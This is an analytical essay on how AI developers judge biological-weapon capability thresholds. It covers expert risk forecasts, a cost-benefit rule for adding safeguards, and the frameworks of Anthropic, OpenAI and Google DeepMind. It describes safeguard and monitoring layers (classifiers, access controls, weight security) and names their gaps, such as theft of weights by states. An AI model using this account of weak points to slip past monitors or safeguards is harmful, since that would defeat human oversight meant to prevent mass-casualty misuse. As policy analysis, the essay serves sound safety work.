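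The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the weights of leading models private and guarded against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards), and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

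The correct comparison for the 0.4% estimate is 1.25%, because 1.5% belongs to a different scenario. That comparison still implies that the protections would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. However, this was the experts' opinion of an ideal package, half of which was outside the AI companies' control.

The same people did badly at predicting AI progress. Most expected the surveyed capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. By April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched that team. A second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

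In a later survey, respondents erred in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the success rate of novices with AI models in the Active Site trial. The actual rate was 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with a median guess of 40%, while superforecasters guessed 16%. Together, the two surveys suggest that experts underestimated how quickly AI would learn to answer hard questions and overestimated how much the answers would help a beginner in the lab.

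Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk given different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the people with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, compared with 5% of those with only the internet, and 1.3% if 50% did. So they expected a fivefold increase in the laboratory success rate to roughly double the risk of an outbreak. That fits Righetti's chain, in which laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

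The median expert in the first survey said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. The second group answered after a model had done so, but before seeing the trial's results they still put the risk at 0.3%. This is not strictly a contradiction, because the surveys asked different people and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But it is a reason to be careful with forecasts of what the risk will be if AI reaches a given capability. People may find a milestone less alarming once it has passed without a disaster.

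### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A developer rarely knows for certain that a model has a dangerous capability. Let *p* be the probability that it does, and *H* the yearly harm to expect if it does and nobody adds a safeguard. Let *r* be the share of that harm the safeguard would remove, and *C* what the safeguard costs in a year, including the useful work it blocks. The expected benefit of the safeguard is then *p* × *r* × *H*, and it is worth having when that exceeds *C*. Rearranged, the rule is to act when:

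*p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*)

As an example with invented figures, suppose *H* is $10 billion, *r* is 0.7 and *C* is $200 million. If the capability is present, the safeguard prevents $7 billion of harm a year, so the cut-off is $200 million divided by $7 billion, or about 2.9%. The developer should therefore add the safeguard even if it thinks there is about a 97% chance that the model lacks the capability.

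The value of *r* depends partly on other companies. If a user blocked by one developer can get the same help from a rival's model, the safeguard prevents less harm than its test results suggest, and the cut-off rises.

A test result changes *p*, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The calculation is easiest with odds. Suppose the developer starts with *p* at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The model then passes a test that 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would pass. Passing is four times as likely if the capability is present, so the odds become 4 to 99 and *p* rises to 3.9%. Later, a better test produces a result that is half as likely if the capability is present as if it is absent, so the odds fall to 2 to 99 and *p* to 2.0%.

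| Stage | *p* | Expected yearly benefit | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1.0% | $70 million | $200 million |
| After the first result | 3.9% | $272 million | $200 million |
| After the second result | 2.0% | $139 million | $200 million |

The calculation helps explain why some tests are more informative when a model fails than when it passes, or the reverse. If 98% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones would pass a question set, a pass only about doubles the odds that a model is dangerous, while a fail divides those odds by 25. Epoch AI saw the same pattern in real question sets.

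The same reasoning applies to Active Site's trial. It had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and so a 64% chance of missing one. If models had no effect, a trial of this kind would find nothing significant about 95% of the time. Its null result was therefore about two-thirds as likely if models doubled the odds as if they had no effect. A developer who had worried about an effect of that size should have worried only somewhat less after the trial.

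Multiplying the odds for each new test works only if the tests' errors are independent. Two question sets that count refusals as wrong answers may both make a model look safe because it refused to answer, and a developer who treats the results as independent will be too confident.

People also start from different values of *p*. Someone who began at 0.1% in the example would reach only 0.4% after the first result and see no need to act. Arguing after the test is unlikely to close that gap, so it helps to agree beforehand on what result would be enough to justify acting.

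Panjabi (2026) gives an example from outside AI in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*. In 2023, his team learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president. Agreeing on the trigger in advance prevented a false alarm and would have made a real emergency hard to dismiss.

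Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI, such as evidence that someone without advanced training had used a model to solve laboratory problems that once needed an expert's judgement. His proposals are less complete than the bird flu example. The measures he pairs with the triggers, including independent testing before release and tools for tracing AI-generated designs, would help officials notice that a trigger had occurred, but officials would still have to decide what to do next. A cut-off for *p* is useful only if a specific safeguard goes with it.

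### Why tightening should come sooner than loosening

Under a literal reading, the rule requires the developer to add the safeguard at 3.9% and remove it at 2.0%. A third test might then require adding it again. A single cut-off works badly when tests are noisy, because *p* can cross it repeatedly while the model stays the same.

Each change is also expensive. Suppose retraining a filter, testing it and warning customers costs $30 million, another invented figure. At 2.0%, removing the safeguard saves $200 million a year and gives up $139 million in expected benefit, a net gain of $61 million, so the change would take about six months to pay for itself. If another test is due in three months and might well reverse the decision, the developer should wait for it.

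Noise and the cost of switching are reasons to hesitate before either tightening or loosening a safeguard. The case for tightening early is that wrongly tightening is easier to undo than wrongly loosening. A developer who tightened wrongly can restore access, and most of the delayed research can resume. If the developer loosened wrongly, users keep whatever they learned from the model, and an epidemic can't be undone. Keeping the safeguard for an extra month at 2.0% has a net cost of only about $5 million, which is a small amount for time to run another test. Tightening can also do irreversible harm, since a patient may die waiting for a treatment, but a pandemic could do such harm to millions of people at once.

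Developers also have to allow for the time it takes to build a safeguard. A developer can switch a filter off in a day but may need weeks or months to build one, and better models arrive in the meantime. Suppose that *p* rises by half a percentage point with each new model, and that building the safeguard takes as long as two model releases. To have it ready when *p* reaches 2.9%, the developer has to start when *p* is 1.9%. The faster AI improves, the earlier the developer has to start. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey about catastrophes of all kinds, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

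A developer could therefore set two cut-offs, tightening safeguards when *p* reaches 2%, say, and loosening them only when it falls to 1%. In the example, the developer would add the safeguard after the first result and keep it after the second. One more result of the same strength would take *p* back to 1%, and the developer could then remove the safeguard.

The lower cut-off has to be one that *p* could fall below after a realistic test. Otherwise, a safeguard that the developer described as temporary will be permanent, and it will keep hindering researchers because of a suspicion that nobody can disprove. Stating the required evidence in advance makes this problem easier to spot.

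### How far to trust the numbers

The obvious objection to the rule is that nobody knows *H*. Anterola and colleagues tried to use expected harm to set common minimum thresholds for AI companies. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks but found too little evidence to support any number for biology. Righetti's central estimate of the added harm was $100 billion a year, within a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. With the invented values of *r* and *C* above, the cut-off would be 2.9% if the harm were $10 billion, 0.29% if it were $100 billion and 0.03% if it were $1 trillion.

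Some decisions are the same across Righetti's entire hundredfold range for *H*. It is often easier to calculate how large *H* would have to be to justify a safeguard than to estimate *H* itself. At a *p* of 3.9%, the safeguard is worth its cost if *H* is more than about $7.4 billion, which is below the entire range. At 0.01%, it isn't worth its cost anywhere in the range. Between 0.03% and 2.9%, the answer depends on the estimate of *H*, and many real disputes probably fall there. In those cases, a developer who chose *H* after seeing the test results could justify almost any decision, which is a good reason to publish the assumptions beforehand.

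A related problem is that rare disasters dominate the sum. Righetti compared several sources on the size of epidemics, and most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the expected harm may therefore come from events of a size that few people have seen. The experts Righetti surveyed also thought that humans were far less likely to cause such an event than the historical record of natural epidemics suggests. In the worked example, leaving out the largest disasters might cut *H* from $10 billion to $4 billion. The cut-off would then rise to 7.1%, and the first test result would no longer justify the safeguard.

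The decision rule should use the mean, but Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths is the median of many simulations. A few very high results pull the mean well above the median. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, which is common when uncertain numbers are multiplied together, the mean would be about four times as high. A developer who used 14,000 deaths in the rule would therefore act too late.

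A sensible developer would estimate risk both with and without the worst disasters, and be open about it when the results differ. Including them without limit can let a tiny probability of an enormous catastrophe justify any restriction, but excluding them means ignoring the outcome that most people want safeguards to prevent.

The cost of lost medical progress is at least as hard to estimate, and it gets less attention. At $8.75 million per life, the $200 million in the example equals about 23 deaths a year. A filter that delayed one important drug could easily do more harm than that, and nobody records the discoveries that blocked scientists would have made. If the true cost were $2 billion, the cut-off would be 29%, and the developer would need much stronger evidence before acting. Blocking work on vaccines could also raise *H*.

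Developers have more control over *C* than over anything else in the formula. If a revision like Anthropic's for Fable 5 cut the cost in the example by 85%, to $30 million, and the safeguard still stopped as much harm, the cut-off would drop from 2.9% to 0.4%. A precise safeguard is worth adding on much weaker evidence than a crude one, so a developer who can't estimate the risk well may still make the decision easier by improving the filter.

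## How company frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe in words what a dangerous model could do and set out the safeguards they would apply to one. None of them publishes a cut-off for the probability that a model is dangerous. The descriptions look similar but differ in whom the model would help, what that person could have done without it, and when the safeguards have to be ready.

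### Whose ability, and compared with what

CB-1 and its nearest equivalent at OpenAI both concern people with some scientific training who are not weapons experts. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July places a model at CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic technical background.

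OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold called High, which a model reaches by giving "novices" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. CB-1 also includes using the threat, so a model that helped only with creating one could reach High without reaching CB-1.

The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to 2021 tools, from the year before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic gives no baseline year for CB-1, so its staff must decide whether "significantly" means compared with a search engine or with the previous year's chatbot.

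CB-2 concerns a much more capable group. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that wants to develop a new weapon but lacks one of the world's few hundred top specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it can make up for the missing specialist all the way from designing the weapon to using it. Anthropic does specify a baseline for this threshold, which is the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must also be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

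A model can reach Critical, OpenAI's upper threshold, in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Or, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could produce a novel or legally regulated threat without human involvement. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold has no equivalent route for automated production of known agents, so a model that could run a laboratory by itself and produce a known pathogen would be Critical at OpenAI but might count only as CB-1 at Anthropic.

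Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it could add severe harm by helping people with low to medium resources. The framework defines these people by their resources rather than their education, and has no separate level for help to experts.

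### What the companies promise, and by when

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | Baseline | What the company plans | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | No year given | Protections at least as strong as its current package, ASL-3 | Continuously |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team without a top specialist | Best AI models of 2023 | Protections of at least that strength over more uses; advice to policymakers | No stage given |
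| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic technical training | Tools of 2021 | Security controls and safeguards against misuse | Security during development; misuse safeguards before outside release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do all the work | No year given | A halt until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | During development |

OpenAI's deadlines are the clearer of the two. The misuse safeguards for a High model must be in place before the company releases it externally, so OpenAI's own staff could use the model before then. The security controls are due earlier because someone could steal the weights at any time. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has promised to stop further development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

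Anthropic originally made a comparable promise to pause, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. At CB-1, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. At CB-2, the argument must also cover well-funded groups, and Anthropic doesn't predict whether it will succeed. It fears that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

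Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument for safety. But that promise applies only to models that pass a separate threshold for automating AI research, so crossing CB-2 would not trigger it. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but outsiders would find it hard to hold the company to that.

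### What ASL-3 contains

ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is the set of protections that Anthropic applies to models it treats as CB-1. The current version includes classifiers at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), red-teaming, threat intelligence and security controls. Anthropic can change the details as long as the protections stay as strong, and it has promised to publish updates in its regular risk reports.

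In October 2024, while it was still building the package, Anthropic published a non-binding plan that explains how the parts fit together. It had four layers:

- **Access controls** set the safeguards for each group of customers. Most people get the standard ones, and a vetted safety tester might get looser ones.
- **Real-time classifiers** check both the user's request and the model's answer. They score the answer as the model writes it, so the system doesn't have to wait for the end before it steps in.
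- **Slower monitoring** looks at conversations afterwards. A cheap model could scan them all and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- **Rapid response** deals with new jailbreaks. Staff retrain the classifiers to catch them and, if that takes time, adjust the model's standing instructions in the meantime.

The plan's security measures mostly aimed to make the model weights hard to reach. No employee would have lasting access to them, and anyone needing temporary access would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. Staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to set out fake weights as bait for intruders, hire outsiders to simulate attacks and search its offices for listening devices.

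These controls aim to stop only some thieves. For CB-1, the current policy refers to precautions against "opportunistic" theft. Anthropic's security standard for ASL-3 also excluded sophisticated insiders and employees under pressure from a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak that works on every request is more likely to cause this than a theft. This is plausible, but a thief could also post the weights online, and nobody could patch the published copy.

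The reasoning doesn't apply to CB-2, because one capable group with a stolen model could be enough. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models at that level with security roughly in line with SL4, the second-highest of RAND's five security levels, which would stop most routine operations by the leading state hackers. The company's own plan for CB-2 doesn't mention SL4. Under that plan, Anthropic would extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. A CB-2 model could therefore have much weaker security than Anthropic thinks such models need.

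### Alert thresholds

Because safeguards take time to build, Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds set below each critical capability level, low enough to flag a model that might reach that level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a plan for safeguards. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release. For models with critical capabilities related to weapons of this kind, Google DeepMind recommends securing the weights at about RAND's second security level (SL2), well below SL4.

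It is hard to know how early an alert threshold should be set. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning roughly that a model trained with six times as much effective computing power as the one tested should still fall below the capability threshold. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had never designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence, and that it had relied on rough estimates. It then dropped the number from its policy. An alert threshold is still better than none, but a company that can't forecast its next model's abilities can't know whether the alert will leave enough time, particularly when it releases models every few weeks.

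### Who decides

All three companies judge their own models. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Google DeepMind leaves the review to internal councils.

At Anthropic, subject experts write a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The report needs approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, which is a sensible exception because that argument is so easy to abuse.

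Outsiders have limited power over these decisions. Anthropic must get an independent review if the trust asks for one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the company's AI research threshold. Passing a biological threshold alone doesn't require a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. At least 200 employees see each report in full and can raise concerns anonymously.

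### Where the flagship models stand in late 2026

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two versions of its current flagship use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos. Anthropic did not place the model at CB-2. Its fullest public explanation of a recent judgement is the *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treated that model as CB-1 "conservatively", without being certain that it had crossed the threshold. It judged the model to be below CB-2 but gave it wider safeguards than CB-1 calls for.

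OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its approach was still based on the Preparedness Framework, though it also published a separate document for regulators. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra with biological safeguards, which the framework requires for models at High. Because the framework calls for a halt at Critical, the release implies that OpenAI judged the model to be below that threshold, unless it had already worked out what safeguards Critical would need.

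Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the alert threshold. That result is a poor guide to the stronger models Google has released since.

### Why no threshold is a test score

These thresholds describe what people could do in the world with a model's help, rather than a test score such as 80%. No safe test measures those real-world abilities directly, so companies use scores as evidence and then judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

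Mythos 5.1 scored high on virology tests, but Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" have crossed CB-1. Anthropic had decided that a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks would be notable, and the model scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. It also scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the expert average. Anthropic's caution is reasonable given the Active Site trial, in which models with strong test results did little to help novices in the laboratory.

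Scores also depend on details unrelated to danger. When Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. If CB-1 had been defined as a score of 0.57, the update would have moved Opus 5 below the threshold and Mythos 5 above it. Anthropic considers differences of this size meaningless, which is a good reason not to base a safeguard on them.

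The problem is worse for CB-2, which has no obvious test. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, teams of biologists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, with help from the model and an AI specialist. Two teams included experts on plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the expert teams' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure.

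Anthropic judged, for several reasons, that the model did not replace scarce expertise, although that result alone suggests it did. The model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and it made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Biologists who red-teamed it gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and none rated it as the equal of a world-leading specialist. Five teams working on one crop disease are also a small sample. The judgement seems right to me on this evidence, but a company that wanted to avoid a threshold could use similar reasoning to explain away almost any result.

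Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams with it had done in an exercise, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model was below CB-2, but he wanted to know what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind, and he doubted that the method would catch a truly dangerous model in advance.

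A company could answer him by announcing beforehand that a feasibility rating of, say, 6 out of 10 would count as crossing CB-2 unless it published specific reasons to think otherwise. This would not turn the threshold into a score, because judgement would still decide the hard cases. But the company would have to explain any decision that a model with that rating had not crossed CB-2.

### Fixed packages and argued cases

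A fixed package of safeguards is easy to check. An auditor can verify that two people must approve access to the weights, or that a classifier screens every answer, without forming any view about bioterrorism. But a fixed list quickly becomes outdated. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic suggested Claude 3 Haiku for the first round of monitoring and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a closer look, and both models are now long out of date. A company bound to that list could have complied fully while attackers used much better tools.

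Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models, and prefers to specify what a developer must prove and which attackers the proof must cover. This lets a company replace a failing safeguard without rewriting its policy. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes an example of such a proof, though for a different danger, models acting against their developers' wishes. The argument has eight numbered claims, several with their own supporting claims, followed by a section on its limitations. Critics can challenge a specific step in an argument like this, which is much harder with a general assurance that a model is safe.

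Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks that independent bodies should ultimately judge whether a developer's argument is strong. For now, the chief executive who wants to release a model also helps decide whether the case for releasing it is good enough. Redactions can also leave outsiders with the conclusion but not the evidence they would need to dispute it.

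OpenAI's approach falls between the two. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and gives examples of what might qualify, which leaves much to judgement. Its promise to halt at Critical looks far easier to audit, since anyone could see whether OpenAI had kept releasing stronger models, but the promise applies only once OpenAI declares a model Critical. Because a halt would be very damaging to the company, it has a strong reason not to make that declaration. Anthropic has less to lose by declaring CB-2, because its plan requires little beyond what it has already done with Mythos 5.1.

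The two designs can work together. Anthropic's plan for CB-1 includes a minimum: its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones the company used. An auditor could test that by running the same attacks against both. Anthropic could set a similar minimum for weight security at CB-2 and justify anything beyond it by argument. At present, the only minimum in the CB-2 plan comes from ASL-3, a package Anthropic designed to protect against less capable attackers.

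## Acting when a threshold can be neither confirmed nor ruled out

Weak models are easy to place below CB-1 or CB-2. With a strong model, a developer usually can't show whether it is above or below the threshold, a situation Anthropic has called the "zone of ambiguity". The decisive test would be to see whether people could make a weapon with the model's help. No company could ethically do that, so developers have to infer the answer from tests that each cover only part of the work of making a weapon.

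A safeguard can be justified even when the chance of a dangerous capability is only a few per cent, so a company can believe that a model is probably below a threshold and still sensibly protect it as if it were above. Anthropic made such a decision in May 2025, OpenAI did the same two months later, and Anthropic went further in June 2026.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released with its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic ran ten kinds of test on it, including a planning trial, expert red-teaming, virology questions and multi-step computer tasks. The most worrying result came from the planning trial, where Opus 4 gave people a large advantage, though the trial showed only that they could write better plans.

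Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but under its policy at the time, the uncertainty was reason enough to apply the stronger safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, kept the lighter safeguards because Anthropic could still rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

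Later evidence hasn't settled whether Opus 4 needed the protections. Active Site's trial, which used models from the same period, found no significant benefit to novices but was too small to rule one out. Applying the protections was still a sound decision, because the ASL-3 classifiers blocked a narrow set of weapons-related requests and allowed most ordinary biology requests.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

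OpenAI faced this problem with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks on its own virtual computer. The company's o3 model was already better than most experts at troubleshooting virology problems, and an agent could also look up papers and analyse data. OpenAI treated the system as High as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is roughly what its High threshold describes.

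That meant misuse safeguards had to be ready at launch. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran automated monitors over conversations and could suspend users who kept making them. The month before, it had warned that it expected its coming models to reach High, so it had some time to prepare.

A precaution like this can easily become permanent. When Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 in September 2026, it reasoned in part that the model was more capable than earlier ones, which it had also treated as CB-1 to be safe. The company says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. That leaves testers more time for harder questions, but it also leaves the original suspicion unexamined, and without examining it a company will not find the evidence it would need to relax the safeguards.

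### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

By June 2026, the hard question for Anthropic was whether its new model had crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. The model came in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. In the system card of 9 June, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

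The strongest evidence on the other side came from the crop-disease exercise, which Anthropic ran with Mythos 5 before repeating it with Mythos 5.1. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5. Three of the biologists knew plant disease well, and two of those were world-leading experts. The other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three plant-disease teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

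Generalists took the top two places, as might be expected if Mythos 5 could stand in for a specialist. This could also be luck, since it would happen one time in five if all six teams were equally good. But specialists ought to be better at a problem in their own field, so even a tie would suggest that the model had made up for some missing expertise. It is impossible to say how much, because no team worked without the model and the figure of 72.5 days is an opinion about work that nobody did.

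Other results pointed the same way. Expert red-teamers described Mythos 5 as the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. On a task modelling unfamiliar biological sequences, it made better predictions than 90% of the skilled people who had tried the task. It also outperformed earlier Claude models on a prediction task from gene-therapy research, and kept its accuracy when testers gave it misleading data to learn from.

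However, Anthropic gave two main reasons for thinking that Mythos 5 could not replace a top specialist. It was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. Its strategic judgement was also poor. It would detect a flaw in a plan but continue with it anyway, and its estimates were so optimistic that reviewers repeatedly made it revise or withdraw them. In a separate exercise, five teams of three used the model to plan catastrophic attacks, and every plan had at least one critical gap.

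Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the CB-2 threshold. It thought the model might already match world-class experts in a few areas, and could probably speed up a well-funded expert team's work on a novel weapon and make the team more likely to succeed. Neither is enough for CB-2, which requires a model to be able to replace a missing specialist. A model that greatly helped a team that already had a specialist could stay below the threshold, even if it added more danger than one that crossed it.

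Anthropic then acted much as if the model had crossed the threshold. It gave Fable 5 a new set of classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model. In the launch post, Anthropic said it was no longer certain its narrow filter was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with dangerous research and models had become better at real scientific work. It also said it had accepted an overly broad filter to release the model sooner, and it narrowed that filter in August.

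At launch, the classifiers for all subjects combined rerouted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average is a poor measure of the burden on biologists, who make up a small share of users and would have encountered the filter in most of their work.

The new filter also did little about theft. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security and acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think states were prioritising this. But CB-2 concerns well-funded groups, and states are the best funded of these. The filter, Anthropic's strongest new precaution, therefore left a gap for the attackers most able to avoid the public service it protected.

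### The same judgement for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

In the repeat with Mythos 5.1, which had five teams, the specialists came out marginally ahead, but the graders struggled to tell the two groups' work apart and gave a generalist team the highest mark for innovation. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic and its partner, the Frontier Design Group, concluded that generalists with the model could largely close the gap in expertise. Specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical details. For example, they saw that some parts of a design could work against each other, which the model had not pointed out.

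The expert red-teamers were less impressed than in June. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no better than Mythos 5, and some rated it lower. Anthropic also asked its science fellows to try designing a dangerous agent. The model contributed a lot to their designs, but the plans were only marginally feasible, and the fellows found they needed their own expertise to ask it useful questions.

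Anthropic expanded its list of disqualifying weaknesses from two to four. One addition was misreporting what a real paper had found. Mythos 5.1 sometimes did this, though it almost never invented citations, which red-teamers had complained about in Mythos 5. The other was poor technical calibration, such as giving guesses without flagging them as guesses, or proposing plans that needed more staff and laboratory space than the user had. Both faults matter for CB-2 because a team without a specialist might not catch them.

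The red-teamers used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's. Anthropic saw similar faults in the final model, but said that the difference modestly lowered its confidence. Some of the evidence for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 may therefore understate the final model's ability. Anthropic kept the wider biology safeguards in place.

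The teams working with Mythos 5.2 in November had two new tasks, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. According to Mowshowitz's account of the system card, a team with relevant expertise wrote the best report. Thirteen of 16 participants on one task and 14 of 16 on the other said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. The graders' estimates of 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 72.5 for Mythos 5 don't show that the newer model saves less time, because the tasks were different.

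Mythos 5.2 still cited papers only superficially related to the problem, and it overestimated how original small changes were. Its other gains were also moderate. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 85.1% on a protein design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic again left the model below CB-2.

Mowshowitz compared the series of small improvements to slowly heating water with a frog in it. If testers check only whether each model is much better than the last, they may find every time that it isn't, even after the small improvements have added up to a far more dangerous model. CB-2 should protect against this because it depends on whether a model can replace a human specialist, not on how much it improves on the last model. In practice, though, many published comparisons are with a model from a few months earlier.

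### Why "not crossed" is the easier answer

CB-2, which Anthropic reworded in 2026, covers the whole path from designing a novel weapon to using it. Someone arguing that a model has crossed the threshold needs evidence about every stage at which a team would normally depend on a top specialist, but a single stage where the model is weak or its ability is unknown is enough to argue that it hasn't. There will always be such a stage, because no ethical test covers the whole path.

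Testers can have strong evidence about every stage of the path and still be unsure about the whole. Suppose the path has six stages, and testers are 90% sure the model is good enough at each. If the stages are independent, testers can be only 53% sure that it is good enough at all six. At 80% for each stage, the figure falls to 26%.

Some of this caution is correct. An attacker who fails at any stage has no weapon, so a serious weakness in the model at one stage lowers the risk. But the stages aren't independent. A model that is good at one kind of biology tends to be good at others, so success at all six is more likely than 53%. A well-funded team might also get past the model's weak stage without its help. Mythos 5's lack of original ideas would matter much less to a team that already had its own.

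The argument is unfair when it counts an untested stage as a failed one. Anthropic couldn't check whether the designs from its Mythos 5 tests would work, and it listed this as a limitation alongside the two weaknesses that kept the model below CB-2. Nobody could responsibly run that experiment for the most dangerous designs. Without the result, testers should remain unsure about that stage and no more confident that the model is safe.

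A threshold that describes a finished weapon doesn't have to default to "not crossed" when the evidence is uncertain. The default depends on which conclusion has to be proved. Anthropic classifies a model like Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless there is "compelling evidence to the contrary", so uncertainty counts towards "crossed". For CB-2, it treats an uncertain case as not crossed. If Anthropic had applied the CB-1 default to CB-2, it would almost certainly have classified Mythos 5 as CB-2, because it was far from having compelling evidence to the contrary.

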